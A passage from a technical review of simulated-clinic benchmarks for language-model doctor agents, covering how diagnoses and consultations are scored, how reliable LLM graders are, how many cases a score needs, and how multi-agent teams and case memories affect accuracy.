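Repeating the same cases reduces the uncertainty that comes from the models' randomness. The rest of the uncertainty comes from which patients happen to be in the test, and only adding more cases can reduce it.

Tang and colleagues ran five runs on their five sets of 300 patients and reported margins for accuracy that average 2.2 points, which they label "standard error". Chance in the choice of patients would give a standard error of about 1.2 points for 1,500 patients, and a standard deviation of about 2.8 points between sets of 300. Either the results varied more than chance predicts, or the margins are actually standard deviations. The answer affects whether a three-point lead is meaningful.

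Anyone trying to reproduce a benchmark score needs to know which of the benchmark's patients the model saw. On AgentClinic, GPT-4 scored 51.6% on the 215 exam-based patients but 40.2% on the English part of the multilingual test, which adapts the same material and has about 107 patients per language.

A report on a simulated clinic should also give the full prompts, the temperature of each agent, the turn limit and what counts towards it, how unfinished or malformed consultations were handled, and the number of runs. Model names should include the version, as in Schmidgall and colleagues' "gpt-4-0613", because companies change models without changing their everyday names. If a builder borrows another clinic's agents, the report should describe any changes to them. *MoBayes* (2026), for example, specifies that it used AgentClinic's conversation rules and grader unchanged.

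Fang and colleagues released 13,962 consultation records, and Kesmen and colleagues keep transcripts and predictions so that others can recompute the scores without running the models again. Such records matter because once a company withdraws the model that played the patient, nobody can repeat the consultations exactly, however well they were documented. An openly available simulator model is safer because anyone can keep a copy.

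## Scoring the diagnosis and how it was reached

A finished consultation produces a diagnosis and a transcript. Every simulated clinic scores the diagnosis, and some also score the questions and tests that led to it. Scoring methods differ, so the same diagnosis can pass in one clinic and fail in another.

### Right or wrong

In AgentClinic, GPT-4 acts as the grader agent and checks whether the doctor agent's closing message matches the reference diagnosis. Schmidgall and colleagues use a language model for this because doctor agents seldom give just the name of a disease. One of their examples is a long sentence that ends with type 2 diabetes "with possible insulin resistance", and another gives only "PE", for pulmonary embolism. An exact text comparison would reject both. MedAgentSim also uses a language model to mark each case true or false, and Almansoori and colleagues reviewed the model's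 logged verdicts by hand. In both clinics, the score is the share of cases that the grader accepts.

Marking each diagnosis right or wrong is easy to understand, but it treats all wrong answers alike. A doctor agent that mistakes a lung clot for pneumonia scores zero, as does one that mistakes it for a sprained ankle. The score also depends on how broadly the grader interprets "same disease".

### How close an answer must be

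The doctor agent that diagnosed an overactive thyroid in a woman with Graves' disease was right about the gland but did not name the cause. Nori and colleagues score diagnoses on a scale from 1 to 5, written by physicians, on which 4 and 5 count as correct. An answer gets a 5 if it matches the reference diagnosis or is a more specific version of it, and a 4 if it names the right disease but a minor detail is missing or slightly off. A 3 means the general category is right but there is a major error, for example in the cause or the site. An answer gets a 3 rather than a 4 if its difference from the reference would change the patient's care. "Overactive thyroid" would probably get a 3 and fail, because doctors treat Graves' disease differently from an overactive nodule.

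The other clinics have no such written scale, although ClinDEF has a rule for subtypes. In one published case, the reference diagnosis is neurofibromatosis, a group of inherited disorders that cause tumours on nerves. The doctor agent answers "neurofibromatosis type 1", which Tang and colleagues count as correct. The answer fits the patient's skin spots, but a grader given only the broad name might also have accepted type 2, a different genetic disease. Reference diagnoses should therefore be as specific as the case evidence allows.

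A grader can also give more than two verdicts. In *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a test of diagnosis from text and images, the grader gives each disease the model considered one of three labels: exact, acceptable or unmatched. A disease can be acceptable because it is on the case's list of reasonable alternatives. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports two scores, a strict one that accepts only the main diagnosis and a looser one that also accepts any listed alternative. The looser score needs careful interpretation because it can credit a wrong diagnosis. If anxiety were on the list for the woman with Graves' disease, a doctor agent that diagnosed anxiety and sent her home would still get credit.

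### AI Hospital's five grades

Fan and colleagues have GPT-4 grade the five parts of the doctor agent's closing report, from symptoms to treatment, against the patient's record. For each part, the grader agent writes a short analysis and then chooses one of four grades, which count from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The researchers rescale the grades to a range of 0 to 100. They do not print the formula, but some of their average scores are as low as 14, so the lowest grade must count as 0 and not as 25:

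score = 100 × (grade − 1) / 3

The four grades are then worth 0, 33, 67 and 100. GPT-4's score of 29 for diagnosis is therefore an average grade, not the percentage of cases it got right. It got the lowest grade in 219 of the 506 cases and averaged about 52 in the other 287, roughly halfway between "partially consistent" and "largely consistent" with the record. An average of 50 could come from a doctor agent that is half right every time or from one that is completely right in half of its cases, and the difference would matter to a hospital.

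The five scores also overlap, so they are not independent evidence. If the diagnosis is wrong, the Chinese prompt requires the grader to find very little agreement with the expert's reasons and treatment as well, so one diagnostic error lowers three scores. The rule is sensible up to a point, since the right treatment for the wrong disease is mostly luck. The English translation of the prompt omits it and only has the grader consider how the diagnosis, reasons and treatment are connected, so anyone who copies that version may get a more lenient grader.

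The standard for the examinations and the treatment is what the original doctor did, so a doctor agent loses marks for ordering a different but equally good test. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their grading of treatment ignores reasonable alternatives.

### Matching lists of diseases

Many patients have several diseases at once, and a single verdict is a poor way to score their diagnoses. Fan and colleagues therefore added a second score. They extract every disease from the doctor agent's report and from the record, link each to its entry in ICD-10 (the World Health Organization's standard list of diseases), and count the matches.

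Suppose that the record of an invented patient lists pneumonia, heart failure and type 2 diabetes, and that the doctor agent names pneumonia and asthma. One disease matches. Precision is the share of the doctor agent's diseases that are in the record, and recall is the share of the recorded diseases that the doctor agent found:

precision = 1/2

recall = 1/3

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = (1/3) / (5/6) = 0.4

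F1 combines precision and recall and stays close to the lower of the two. A doctor agent therefore cannot get a high F1 by naming fifty diseases, which would raise recall but greatly lower precision.

A right-or-wrong grader would probably accept this answer if the only reference diagnosis in the case file were pneumonia, and would reject it if the only one were heart failure. The scale used by Nori and colleagues gives a 3 to a correct diagnosis listed with an unrelated one, so the answer would fail even with pneumonia as the reference.

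The number of diseases a model lists also limits its score. The average record contains about 3.5 diseases, judging by the precision, recall and number of diseases that Fan and colleagues report for each model. GPT-4 named 1.5 on average, so even if every one had been correct, its recall could not have exceeded 43%, nor its F1 0.60. The doctor agent's prompt asks for a precise and specific diagnosis but does not ask for every disease. A builder who scores recall should tell the doctor agent to give a complete list.

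ICD-10 makes the comparison more consistent, but someone still has to choose how much of each code to compare. Graves' disease has the code E05.0 and an unspecified overactive thyroid has E05.9. They match if the program compares only the first three characters, but not if it compares the whole code. Fan and colleagues used this method only for diseases because they found no comparable tools for linking symptoms and examinations to standard lists.

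### Turns, findings and costs

None of these scores reveals whether the doctor agent reached its diagnosis sensibly. ClinDEF adds several that concern the consultation itself. One is the number of turns that a doctor agent needs to reach a correct diagnosis. Others count its findings. Each reply from the patient or examiner agent carries a tag, positive if, for example, the patient has the symptom in question and negative if not. The positive hit rate is the share of positive findings among all findings:

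hit rate = positive / (positive + negative)

Tang and colleagues treat more positive findings and fewer negative findings as better. The second preference is questionable, because ruling diseases out is a large part of diagnosis. For example, a doctor who sees a patient with chest pain asks about several dangerous causes, hoping to rule them out.

In two consultations printed in ClinDEF, the model with the lower hit rate, meaning the share of its findings that were positive, got the higher score for consultation quality. GPT-4.1-mini correctly diagnosed a displaced lens in the eye after 8 positive and 16 negative findings, a hit rate of 33%. It had asked about injury, family history and loose joints, which could have explained the displacement. Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed neurofibromatosis after 5 positive findings and 1 negative, a hit rate of 83%. ClinDEF scores the quality of the consultation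 separately, and gave GPT-4.1-mini 81 out of 100 and Gemini 66. That score rewards evidence for and against alternative diagnoses, which the doctor agent can hardly collect without negative findings.

Information theory gives another reason to doubt that the hit rate should be as high as possible. If the doctor agent expects a yes with probability p, the average information in the answer, measured in bits, is:

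H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The expected information from a yes-or-no question is greatest, at 1 bit, when both answers are equally likely. It falls to 0.47 bits when the doctor agent is 90% sure of a yes, and to zero when the agent is certain. A doctor agent with a hit rate near 100% may therefore be asking questions whose answers it can already predict. But a 50% hit rate isn't necessarily ideal, because the formula leaves out how much each answer matters for the diagnosis. The hit rate is more useful for describing a doctor agent's style than for ranking it. The tags are also unreliable, because ClinDEF's prompts don't make clear whether "positive" means abnormal or merely relevant to the disease.

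Nori and colleagues measure efficiency in dollars. They charge $300 for each visit and add the price of every test, using a program that looks up prices in a 2023 list from a large American health system. All the questions the doctor agent asks before it next orders tests count as one visit. The cost discourages a doctor agent from ordering every scan available, which the turn limit alone may not do. However, price is only a rough substitute for harm, because an MRI is expensive but fairly safe, and some cheaper procedures are riskier.

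### ClinDEF's quality score

For the quality score, language models read the whole transcript and mark it on seven criteria:

| Criterion | Points | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Main complaint | 10 | Explores when it began, where it is, how bad it is and what affects it; spots a warning sign |
| History | 10 | Covers present and past illnesses, medicines, allergies, family and social history |
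| Evidence | 20 | Supports every judgement with a finding |
| Tests | 10 | Orders tests that fit the suspected diseases, and explains why |
| Alternatives | 10 | Ranks at least three plausible diseases, including dangerous ones |
| Diagnosis | 30 | Fits all the evidence; labelled as preliminary if the evidence is thin |
| Uncertainty | 10 | Admits what is uncertain, plans how to check it and tells the patient the risks |

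Tang and colleagues write the total as a weighted sum:

Q = Σ w_d × s_d

If each criterion's score s runs from 0 to 100, the weights w are 0.1 for each of five criteria, 0.2 for evidence and 0.3 for diagnosis. The weighted total is then the same as the sum of the points in the table.

A doctor agent could therefore get the diagnosis completely wrong and still score 70. In practice, a wrong diagnosis seems to lower the other marks too. In a case of rickets, a bone disease in children, Llama 4 Scout diagnosed a disorder of the nervous system and scored 35, with 10 of the 30 points for diagnosis and 5 of the 20 for evidence. The graders know the correct answer when they mark the conversation, so they may consider a reasonable question pointless because it led away from the disease.

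Some of the scoring rules conflict with each other or with the consultation's format. A doctor agent that covers five of the six parts of the history gets 10 points under the graders' prompt but 8 under the published marking scheme. The uncertainty criterion is a larger problem. For full marks, a doctor agent needs to plan a follow-up and explain the risks to the patient, but its prompt requires a single disease name as the diagnosis, and the consultation ends there. No model averaged more than 4.0 out of 10 on this criterion. Tang and colleagues interpret the low scores as overconfidence, which may well be part of the cause, but the doctor agent also has no chance to discuss its doubts after giving the diagnosis.

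ClinDEF's main results table lists the wrong quality score for six of the 15 models, so the table in its appendix is the better source. For example, the main table lists 63.7 for GPT-5-mini, but the model's seven marks in the appendix add up to 69.5.

### Questions that a doctor should ask

ClinDEF uses the same seven criteria for every patient. MedDialogRubrics, by contrast, has a separate checklist for each of its 5,200 synthetic patients, with more than 60,000 items in total, or about a dozen per patient. The items are questions that a competent doctor would ask, and they fall into six categories:

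- details of the main symptom
- warning signs of an emergency
- questions that distinguish between possible diseases
- medical history and personal risks
- work, travel and habits
- effects on daily life

Gong and colleagues start from medical guidelines. One language model proposes a list of items for the patient, and a second scores the list for relevance, completeness and clarity. A further check tests whether the list covers the warning signs. If the list fails either test, another model revises it and the process repeats. Three experts then vote on each item, which stays if at least two want to keep it. The researchers merge duplicates and reword items according to the experts' comments.

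After the consultation, a grader decides whether the doctor agent covered each item. The score is the share of the items covered, weighted by importance:

S = Σ Iᵢmᵢ / Σ Iᵢ

Here I is the importance of item i, and m is 1 if the doctor agent covered it and 0 if not. Suppose the checklist for the woman with Graves' disease had three items: weight change (importance 5), thyroid trouble in the family (3) and effect on sleep (2). A doctor agent that asked only about her weight would score 5/10, or 50%.

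The weights only partly correct the usual weakness of checklists, since a doctor agent could skip the most important question here and still get 50% by asking the other two. The score also ignores the diagnosis, so a doctor agent that asks every question but names the wrong disease gets full marks. It is therefore useful alongside accuracy. A doctor agent with high accuracy and a low checklist score may be guessing well from little information, while the reverse suggests that it collects facts without understanding them.

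A doctor agent can also get a low checklist score because it is efficient. Consultations in MedDialogRubrics last at most 12 turns, so an agent that asks one question at a time would have to cover a checklist item on nearly every turn to score well. An agent that recognises the disease early has little reason to ask about the patient's travels and sleep. Whether it should ask anyway is a medical judgement that is built into the checklist before the consultation starts.

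### Checking the grader

Deciding whether two disease names match is much easier than diagnosing a patient, and language models can do it very well. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), three physicians independently judged each answer. The language-model grader agreed with their consensus on whether the diagnosis was correct in every case, while the individual physicians agreed with the consensus 92.7% of the time.

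Nori and colleagues had physicians grade 112 answers, half from their best doctor agent and half from human doctors. The physicians disagreed with the grader, OpenAI's o3, on only five, and considered it too strict in four of those. The researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.87 for the human doctors' answers and 0.70 for the doctor agent's. The second figure is modest despite so few disagreements because kappa falls when nearly all the answers are correct. For example, two graders who each accept 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time, so two graders who accept answers at that rate and agree on 95% of them have a kappa of only 0.72.

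Other graders are too lenient. *ROUNDS* (2026), which tests whether models revise a diagnosis for good reasons, used GPT-5-mini to grade answers that simpler software could not settle. Two resident physicians reviewed 70 of its decisions. The grader rarely missed a valid match, but the physicians confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted. These were the hard cases, so the error rate over all answers should be lower. *ROUNDS* also takes the useful precaution of giving the grader a list of possible diagnoses without marking the correct one. The grader decides only which of them the answer describes, so it cannot stretch a vague answer to fit the correct one.

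The effect of such errors on a score is easy to calculate. If a doctor agent is right in a share p of cases, and the grader rejects a share r of correct answers and accepts a share f of wrong ones, then:

reported accuracy = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

If the grader marks 2% of correct diagnoses wrong (r) and 10% of wrong diagnoses correct (f), a doctor agent that is right in 50% of cases scores 54%, and one that is right in 70% scores 71.6%. Both scores are too high and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 17.6, but the order stays the same. The ranking can change only if the grader's error rates differ between doctor agents. If f were 20% for one agent and 10% for another, and both were right half the time, the first would score five points higher.

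A model used as a grader might favour its own text, and GPT-4 is both the grader and one of the doctor agents in AgentClinic. Schmidgall and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4's judgements agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But that research tested preferences between answers, which is a different task from matching diseases, and the clinicians who rated AgentClinic's conversations did not rate its grader. *ROUNDS* tested for favouritism and found that GPT-5-mini agreed with the physicians about as often on its own answers (78.9%) as on other models' (81.0%). This is only mildly reassuring, because the review included just ten of its own answers. How often it accepted its own wrong answers would also be a more direct test than overall agreement.

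ClinDEF tries to reduce favouritism by having five models assign the quality score: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. None of them is tested as a doctor agent, although four come from companies whose other models are. For each criterion, Tang and colleagues drop the highest and lowest marks and average the other three. Marks of 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 give 6.67, and raising the 8 to 10 changes nothing. But if bias towards the doctor agent raises one of the 6s to 9, the result rises to 7.33. A plain average would rise slightly less, from 6.8 to 7.4. Dropping the extremes therefore protects against a wild mark but not against a moderate bias in a grader that otherwise gives low marks.

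To validate the panel, two physicians and a doctoral student with clinical training marked a total of 450 cases using the same instructions. The correlation between the models' marks and each expert's was 0.80 to 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. This supports using the score to compare doctor agents. It is weaker evidence that the scores are at the right level, because a panel that gave every consultation ten points too many would have the same correlation. The total scores could also correlate strongly even if the marks for a single criterion, such as uncertainty, correlated poorly.

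*AI Consilium* (2026), a test of models that give second opinions, recommends checking a grader against physicians separately for each criterion. It cites research in which even the best of five language models reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining the models into a jury helped little. Checklist items are also hard to grade. Gong and colleagues compared the majority vote of a three-model panel with experts' verdicts on 300 cases and got an F1 of 75% to 79%, averaged over covered and uncovered items. The panel probably gets two or three of the dozen or so items per patient wrong. Two of its members, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the four doctor agents in the test.

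Human experts also disagree about these scores. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared rankings from a jury of models and a second human panel with those of the original expert panels. For diagnoses, the jury's rankings had a correlation of 0.68 with the original panels' rankings, compared with 0.40 for the second panel, though the second panel scored only 30 cases. For the quality of reasoning, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.31. A grader therefore can't be expected to agree perfectly with one group of physicians, and a builder should measure how well physicians agree with each other before concluding that the grader is at fault.

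A grader that agrees with physicians on one kind of case can still disagree with them on another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared grading by three leading models with grading by physicians on five sets of medical cases. Claude agreed with the physicians slightly better than they agreed with each other on two of the sets, but on a third its agreement was only about 30%. GPT-5 was the most generous of the three models on one set, but on another its average score was 59%, compared with 74% from physicians. A builder should therefore have physicians check the grader on the simulated clinic's own cases. About a hundred answers, half accepted and half rejected, with some from every doctor agent, are enough to reveal whether the grader is seriously biased toward leniency or harshness.

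### How many cases a score needs

Even with a perfect grader, a score depends on which patients happen to be in the test. For n cases and an accuracy of p, the usual margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

In 95 out of 100 such tests, the true accuracy will lie within about this distance of the score. MedAgentSim's best result on its smaller set of exam cases is 70.8% of 106, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.708 × 0.292 / 106), or about 9 points either way. The table gives the ranges for the same doctor agent, which runs on Llama 3.3, on all five sets that Almansoori and colleagues used, calculated with the Wilson formula because it works better for small samples.

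| Cases | Number | Score | 95% range | Value of one case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal puzzles | 15 | 26.7% | 11% to 52% | 6.7 points |
| Journal puzzles, extended | 120 | 28.3% | 21% to 37% | 0.8 points |
| Exam questions | 106 | 70.8% | 61% to 79% | 0.9 points |
| Exam questions, extended | 214 | 72.0% | 66% to 78% | 0.5 points |
| Hospital records | 288 | 79.5% | 74% to 84% | 0.3 points |

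On the 15 journal puzzles, Llama 3.3 got three diagnoses right (20.0%) in the basic version of the clinic and four (26.7%) in the full one. The difference is a single case, though Almansoori and colleagues call it a substantial improvement. On the hospital records, its score rose from 36.8% to 79.5%, a gain far too large to be due to chance.

When two doctor agents see the same patients, comparing their ranges is needlessly cautious. Only the cases that one solves and the other fails help to show which is better. For example, the two best versions of Llama 3.3 in MedAgentSim solved 75 and 73 of the 106 exam cases. Suppose they differed on ten cases, with one right on six and the other on four. Two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about three times out of four. Chance would become an unlikely explanation only if the split reached nine to one, since equally good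 agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. This comparison requires the result for each case, which researchers should publish along with the averages.

Schmidgall and colleagues report Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy as 62.1% ± 3.3, where 3.3 is one standard error. The 95% interval in their appendix runs from 55% to 68%, so a reader who took ± 3.3 for the 95% margin of error would think the result about twice as precise as it is.

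A builder needs about 900 cases to measure an accuracy of 70% with a margin of error of three percentage points. Halving that margin takes four times as many cases.

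## Helping the doctor agent with discussion, memory and tools

A builder can often raise a doctor agent's score without replacing the model it runs on. The agent can discuss the case with other agents, draw on lessons from earlier patients or look things up. Published results range from no gain to more than double the original score. Many experiments changed several things at once, so it can be hard to tell what produced a gain.

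### Several doctors and a coordinator

Fan and colleagues added a procedure called dispute resolution to AI Hospital. It uses two or more doctor agents, each running on a different model, and a coordinator that has no access to the patient's record. It works as follows:

1. Each doctor agent interviews the patient agent separately, requests its own tests and writes a report.
2. The coordinator collects the symptoms and test results from all the doctor agents, checks disputed facts with the patient and examiner agents, and writes a summary.
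3. The coordinator compares the reports and lists up to three points of disagreement, starting with the most important.
4. Each doctor agent reads the summary, the other reports and the list. It then adopts whatever it finds more reasonable in the other reports or keeps its own view.
5. The coordinator looks for remaining disagreements. If it finds any, it writes a new list and the doctor agents argue again, up to a fixed number of rounds.
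6. The coordinator writes the final report.

The two doctors were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with Wenxin-4.0 added as the third. The scores are AI Hospital's usual grades out of 100.

| Doctors | Symptoms | Examinations | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 69.0 | 25.1 | 29.4 |
| Two, without dispute resolution | 75.5 | 43.0 | 35.6 |
| Two, with dispute resolution | 78.1 | 47.1 | 38.1 |
| Three, with dispute resolution | 80.3 | 49.6 | 39.6 |
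| GPT-4 with all the information | 100 | 100 | 58.9 |

Most of the gain in diagnosis came from adding GPT-3.5, although it scored only 23.9 on its own. Adding it raised the score by 6.2 points even without dispute resolution. Dispute resolution then added 2.5 points and the third doctor 1.5, both smaller than the margins of 2.6 to 2.8 points that Fan and colleagues give for each score.

A likely reason is that two interviews uncover more than one. GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4 for examinations (31.0 against 25.1), so it presumably ordered useful tests that GPT-4 did not. One way to check this is to ask how much of the distance between GPT-4 alone and GPT-4 with all the information each arrangement covers:

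share = (score − GPT-4 alone) / (full information − GPT-4 alone)

Two doctors without dispute resolution cover 21% of the distance for symptoms, 24% for examinations and 21% for diagnosis. With dispute resolution, all three shares are 29%. Three doctors cover 36%, 33% and 35%. Diagnosis thus improves about as much as the information does, so the arguments themselves explain little of the improvement.

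This is only a rough check, because a diagnosis doesn't necessarily improve in proportion to the facts behind it. Discussion may also have raised the scores for symptoms and examinations, by adding to the final report facts that one doctor would have left out. A better test would give GPT-4 the coordinator's summary from step 2 and have it diagnose alone. If it scored about 38, a builder could skip the rounds of argument.

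The group of three doctors also lists more diseases than GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 named an average of 1.5 per patient, half of which were in the patient's record. The group named 3.2, and 40% of those were in the record. This means the group named about half a correct disease more per patient, but also 1.2 more wrong ones. Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses a similar method, with a panel of simulated physicians.

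A consultant who only gives advice seems to help less. Zhang (2026) tested this in *MEDEVOEVAL*, using Chinese exam questions turned into consultations. The doctor agent could call one consultant per case, who read the conversation so far but could not question the patient or order tests. With GLM-5 in both roles, strict accuracy, which requires an exact diagnosis and a treatment plan without major errors, was 32% without the consultant and 33% with it, over 100 cases. With the consultant, the doctor agent took 1.3 more turns per case and ordered 0.6 fewer tests. The drop in tests may not reflect better judgement, because the consultant's reply form only let it recommend another question or a final diagnosis, with no direct way to recommend a test.

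### Adding agents one at a time

*MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026) built a larger team of agents and measured what each one contributed. It tested the team on 4,421 cases from five public collections, with GPT-4o in the doctor's roles. There is no examiner agent, so the patient agent also reports test results, and it answers "I don't know" when the case description lacks the information. In the basic version, one agent asks the questions and another lists three possible diagnoses after each answer, with a confidence score for each. The consultation ends when a diagnosis reaches 95% confidence or after 20 turns.

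The basic version was right in 47.1% of cases, averaged over the five collections. Two changes to the instructions raised this to 51.7%. The questioning agent had to ask for the patient's age and sex first, and it was told how many questions it had left.

The researchers then showed the questioning agent the three current diagnoses and told it to ask questions that would distinguish between them. Accuracy was 52.8% when this began at turn 10, 50.4% at turn 5 and only 34.7% at turn 2. After one or two answers, the diagnoses are little more than guesses, yet the remaining questions focus on them, a problem doctors call anchoring. AI Hospital's procedure largely avoids this because its doctors finish their interviews before they see each other's opinions.

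Sanghvi and colleagues started from the version that scored 52.8% and added four more agents, first separately and then together. They also removed each one in turn from the complete team.

| Agent | Accuracy when added alone | Accuracy of the full team without it |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser, which rewrites the conversation as a case note | 54.9% | 54.4% |
| Panel of nine specialists and a general physician | 51.1% | 55.7% |
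| Search of a medical knowledge graph | 51.7% | 56.0% |
| Agent that lists missing evidence | 50.6% | 55.5% |

The full team reached 57.4% accuracy, compared with 66.8% for GPT-4o when given the whole case. Three of the four agents lowered accuracy when added alone, yet removing any of them from the full team also lowered accuracy. The specialists often repeated one another's diagnoses, which raised the confidence score and ended consultations too early. The agent that listed missing evidence got more information from the patient, but it mostly looked for facts that would confirm the leading diagnosis. In the full team, the specialists and the knowledge graph supply other diagnoses for it to investigate.

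A builder who tested each agent alone and kept only the helpful ones would have reached only 54.9%. The summariser helps on its own by better organising the facts the diagnosing agent already has, so not every improvement comes from asking more questions.

The design helps other models less than it helps GPT-4o. It raised average accuracy by about two points with Grok-4.1 and three with DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with ten with GPT-4o. On the 988 published case reports, Grok-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each scored more than five points lower with the full team than with the basic version. Sanghvi and colleagues had chosen each layer by its score with GPT-4o on the same cases, so they may have partly tuned the team to that model. Anyone who uses such a design with another model should test its parts again.

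### MedAgentSim's two memories

None of the teams above has a memory of earlier patients. Agent Hospital, a simulated hospital from 2024, let its doctor agents draw on past cases, but Almansoori and colleagues object that those doctors received a complete report on each patient. Memory could help them reason about the facts but not find them. MedAgentSim combines memory with a patient interview.

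The simulation has a generation mode, which invents the illness, a control mode, which has a human player, and a dataset mode, in which the patient agent answers from a case file. The published scores come from dataset mode. To test how realistic the agents are, two doctors each watched four recordings and guessed which participant, if any, was human. They were right three times out of eight, while random guessing among the four possible answers would average two. Eight guesses are too few to show that the agents are realistic.

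Once the doctor agent has finished its interview, the system goes through these steps:

1. It converts the case into a list of numbers, such that similar cases get similar numbers, and finds the most similar cases in its two memories. One memory holds the full conversations and diagnoses of solved cases. The other holds lessons from mistakes that the doctor agent later corrected.
2. Several doctor agents read the conversation together with this material, reason step by step and each propose a diagnosis. The majority decides.
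3. The system compares the result with the reference diagnosis. If it is right, the case goes into the memory of solved cases.
4. If it is wrong, the doctor agent reflects on its mistake and tries again. If the second attempt is right, the lesson goes into the other memory. If not, the system discards the case.

Almansoori and colleagues do not say whether a correct second attempt counts towards the score. It should not count, because by then the doctor agent knows that its first answer was wrong, and a real doctor would not find that out so quickly.

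They added the parts in sequence on the 106 exam cases:

| Version | Llama 3.3 | Correct cases | Mistral | Correct cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 54.7% | 58 | 45.3% | 48 |
| With test results | 59.4% | 63 | 47.2% | 50 |
| With memory | 65.1% | 69 | 51.9% | 55 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 68.9% | 73 | 52.8% | 56 |
| With majority vote | 70.8% | 75 | 53.8% | 57 |

Memory brought the largest gain for both models, but it was only six cases for Llama 3.3 and five for Mistral. Voting added two cases for Llama 3.3 and one for Mistral. It can correct a reasoning error, but it can't supply a fact the interview missed, because all the voters read the same conversation. Since each part was added on top of the earlier ones, a different order might have given different gains, as MeDxAgent's results suggest.

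The gains on other cases varied widely. In the table, each arrow runs from the basic version's score to the full version's. The last column gives MeDxAgent's scores on the same collections, also with GPT-4o.

| Cases | MedAgentSim, Llama 3.3 | MedAgentSim, GPT-4o | MeDxAgent, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 journal puzzles | 24.2% → 28.3% | 25.8% → 27.5% | 41.7% |
| 214 exam questions | 53.3% → 72.0% | 52.3% → 67.8% | 71.5% |
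| 288 hospital records | 36.8% → 79.5% | 34.4% → 75.3% | 76.0% |

Memory might explain the jump on the hospital records if the same diagnoses keep coming back. The system uses the reference diagnoses to help fill its memory, so a doctor agent that meets its fifth patient with appendicitis can look up four earlier cases with the correct answer attached. It can also learn how the hospital words its diagnoses. The journal puzzles seldom share a disease, so memory would help little there, which fits the small gains.

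But repeated diagnoses are unlikely to account for the whole jump. Suppose that memory made Llama 3.3 right every time a diagnosis came back and had no effect otherwise. To get from 36.8% to 79.5%, the share of patients with a repeated diagnosis would have to be:

(79.5 − 36.8) / (100 − 36.8) = 68%

MeDxAgent is stronger evidence against this explanation, since it scored 76.0% on the same records without remembering any earlier patient.

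Test results may also explain the jump. Almansoori and colleagues say the basic version has an examiner agent, but their step-by-step comparison starts from the same 54.7% and then adds test results. If the basic version had no test results, adding them could account for much of the jump, since hospital records contain far more of them than exam questions do. Leaks may contribute too. Sanghvi and colleagues report that MedAgentSim's case files occasionally contain information that reveals the diagnosis, and a more thorough doctor agent would be more likely to find it.

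Almansoori and colleagues don't mention using separate cases to fill the memory. They also don't report how often diagnoses repeat or whether they empty the memory between collections. Emptying it matters because the collections may overlap. If MedAgentSim's sets of 106 and 214 exam cases both come from AgentClinic's 215, they share at least 105 cases, and a memory kept from the smaller set would contain the answers to about half of the larger one.

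### Memory and new patients

A fair test of memory would need several precautions:

- Fill the memory with one group of patients and test the doctor agent on another, with no patient in both.
- Stop adding to the memory during the test. If learning on the job is what the builder wants to measure, run the cases in several orders, because the first patients meet an almost empty memory.
- Report accuracy separately for diagnoses that are in the memory and diagnoses that are not.
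- Give the doctor agent without memory the same test results and about the same number of model calls.

After each consultation in Zhang's MedEvoEval, the grader agent writes short rules based on what went right or wrong, such as asking about heart risks and ordering an ECG if chest pain gets worse with exertion. Before each later decision, the doctor agent sees the three stored rules whose wording best matches the current case. Qwen-Turbo, a fairly weak model, went through the same 500 patients four times, once without memory and three times with a memory that kept growing.

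| Patients | Memory | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500, first run | None | 9.2% |
| Same 500 | Empty at the start | 13.6% |
| Same 500 | Filled by one earlier run | 27.6% |
| Same 500 | Filled by two earlier runs | 34.2% |
| 200 new patients | None | 26.0% |
| Same 200 new patients | Filled by three earlier runs on the 500 | 29.5% |

Accuracy rose by 25 points on familiar patients but only 3.5 points on new ones, a gain of seven patients out of 200 that could easily be chance. In the first run with memory, when most of the 500 patients were still new, accuracy also rose by only 4.4 points. Most of the improvement therefore seems to depend on having seen the same patient before. The new patients were easier from the start, so the two groups can be compared on their gains but not on their raw accuracy.

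Memory did shorten consultations with new patients, by 0.9 turns on average. It also raised a combined score that rewards good answers and deducts points for turns and tests. Well over a third of the increase in score came from the shorter consultations. Even this test was not entirely strict, because the memory kept growing during it and all the patients came from the same exam collection.

Zhang also checked whether the content of the rules matters. The doctor agent had a fixed memory and 100 patients, and got either rules that fitted the case or rules chosen for a different case. Strict accuracy was 30% with fitting rules and 25% with the wrong ones, again a difference that could be due to chance. The only reliable effect of the fitting rules was that the agent ordered more tests.

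A program that repaired malformed messages, a much simpler aid than memory, raised Qwen3.5's overall score on 80 cases from 0.34 to 0.46 out of 1. Memory had produced a smaller gain for Qwen-Turbo on new patients, from 0.34 to 0.39. It makes sense to fix formatting errors before building a memory, partly because a gain attributed to memory could otherwise come from the agent learning the right format.

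In *EMR*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also store lessons from successes and failures, sorted into general principles, common patterns and single cases. Their system did better than earlier teams of medical agents, but the tests were written multiple-choice questions, so the result does not show that memory helps a doctor agent ask better questions.

### Notebooks, textbooks and web searches

AgentClinic gives its doctor agent a simpler memory, a notebook of at most 1,000 characters. After each patient, the agent learns the correct diagnosis and rewrites the notebook. Schmidgall and colleagues forbid notes about specific diseases, so storing answers is much harder than in MedAgentSim. A typical note is that the timing and onset of symptoms can be informative.

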